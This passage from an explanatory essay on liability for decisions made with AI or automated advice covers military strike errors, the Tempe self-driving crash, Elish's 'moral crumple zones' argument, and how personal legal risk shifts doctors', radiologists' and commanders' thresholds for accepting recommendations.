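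Armies can also discipline their own members for carelessness. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook the building for a Taliban position, and at least 42 people died. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none with a crime, because it concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. No AI was involved, but an officer who relied on an AI system in good faith could expect similar treatment.

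Victims of a military mistake are much less likely to win compensation in court than Benavides Leon's family was. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the claims against both because American law bars suits over combat activities in wartime. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. Because of the bar on combat suits, a company whose software recommends targets faces far less legal risk than one whose software steers a car.

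### Does the nearest person take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human operator for the failures of a system the operator had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the company and its technology's reputation. Her examples include the reactor operators at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left them to handle a confusing situation.

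The outcome in Tempe looks much like this, since only the operator faced criminal charges. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) also gives the argument some support. In the experiment, participants judged crashes in which a person and a car shared control. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the car less than its error seemed to deserve.

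Critics can reply that operators sometimes deserve much of the blame. The operator in Tempe, for example, was streaming a television show. Operators would have less reason to resist distraction if nobody held them responsible. Elish's examples are also individual cases, so they can show that operators take the blame for a system's failures but not how often. The manufacturer can also face the heavier financial penalty. In Benavides, the jury found the driver twice as much at fault as Tesla but awarded punitive damages only against Tesla.

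The type of case may explain much of the difference. A prosecutor needs a person who did something wrong, and the operator is the easiest to identify. A victim's lawyer looks for a defendant who can pay, usually the company. Elish's argument therefore seems strongest in criminal and disciplinary cases, and in armed forces, where victims can seldom sue anyone. The argument can hold even when the operator is also at fault, because an employer who leaves one person to watch a nearly perfect machine for hours can expect her attention to drift, and is partly to blame when it does.

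### How liability changes the decision

The threshold formula compares the losses from following wrong advice with those from rejecting right advice, but these losses often fall on other people. An operator who thinks mainly of herself will instead compare the lawsuits, punishment or damage to her reputation that each mistake would bring. The law improves her decisions only if it makes the ratio of her personal losses similar to the ratio of the losses in the formula.

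Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment, and wrongly accepting it would hurt the patient as much as wrongly rejecting it. The doctor should accept the recommendation if it is more than 50% likely to be right. But if she expects to lose four times as much after a failed unusual treatment as after a failed standard one, her own threshold rises to 80%, and she will reject advice that is 70% likely to be right. Price and colleagues predicted this under-reliance.

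Liability can push a radiologist the other way. A needless recall seldom leads to a lawsuit, while a missed cancer that the AI had marked gives the patient's lawyer a written record of the correct answer. Suppose a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall for patients, but 1,000 times as bad for the radiologist. She would then recall women even for marks that are right only once in 500 cases. For every cancer found that way, 499 healthy women would go through further tests, so the recalls would do patients about five times as much harm as good. But when the AI marks nothing, agreeing with it gives her some protection, so she has less reason to keep looking.

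A hospital could reduce this pressure by recording the AI's false alarm rate, so that a jury could see how many warnings a careful radiologist has to dismiss. The hospital could also keep the radiologist's reasons for each rejection, although a busy doctor may find it quicker to accept a warning than to write down why she rejected it.

Liability probably influences drivers less than manufacturers, because drivers already risk their own lives by not watching the road. A company that expects to pay part of the damages has a reason to improve its warnings and monitoring. But it also has a reason to protect itself with disclaimers that few owners read, and to sell a very capable system as Level 2 so that the driver remains legally in charge.

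Military law gives a commander little personal reason to reject a recommendation. He is unlikely to face a court for approving a wrong target in good faith, but if he refuses to strike a real launcher and it then kills his soldiers, he has to explain himself to his superiors and the soldiers' families. If he expects both mistakes to harm him equally, it is in his interest to approve any strike whose target is more than 50% likely to be real, even when the danger to civilians would justify acting only at 99%. An army could correct this without a treaty by disciplining officers who skip a feasible check, even when the target turns out to be real.
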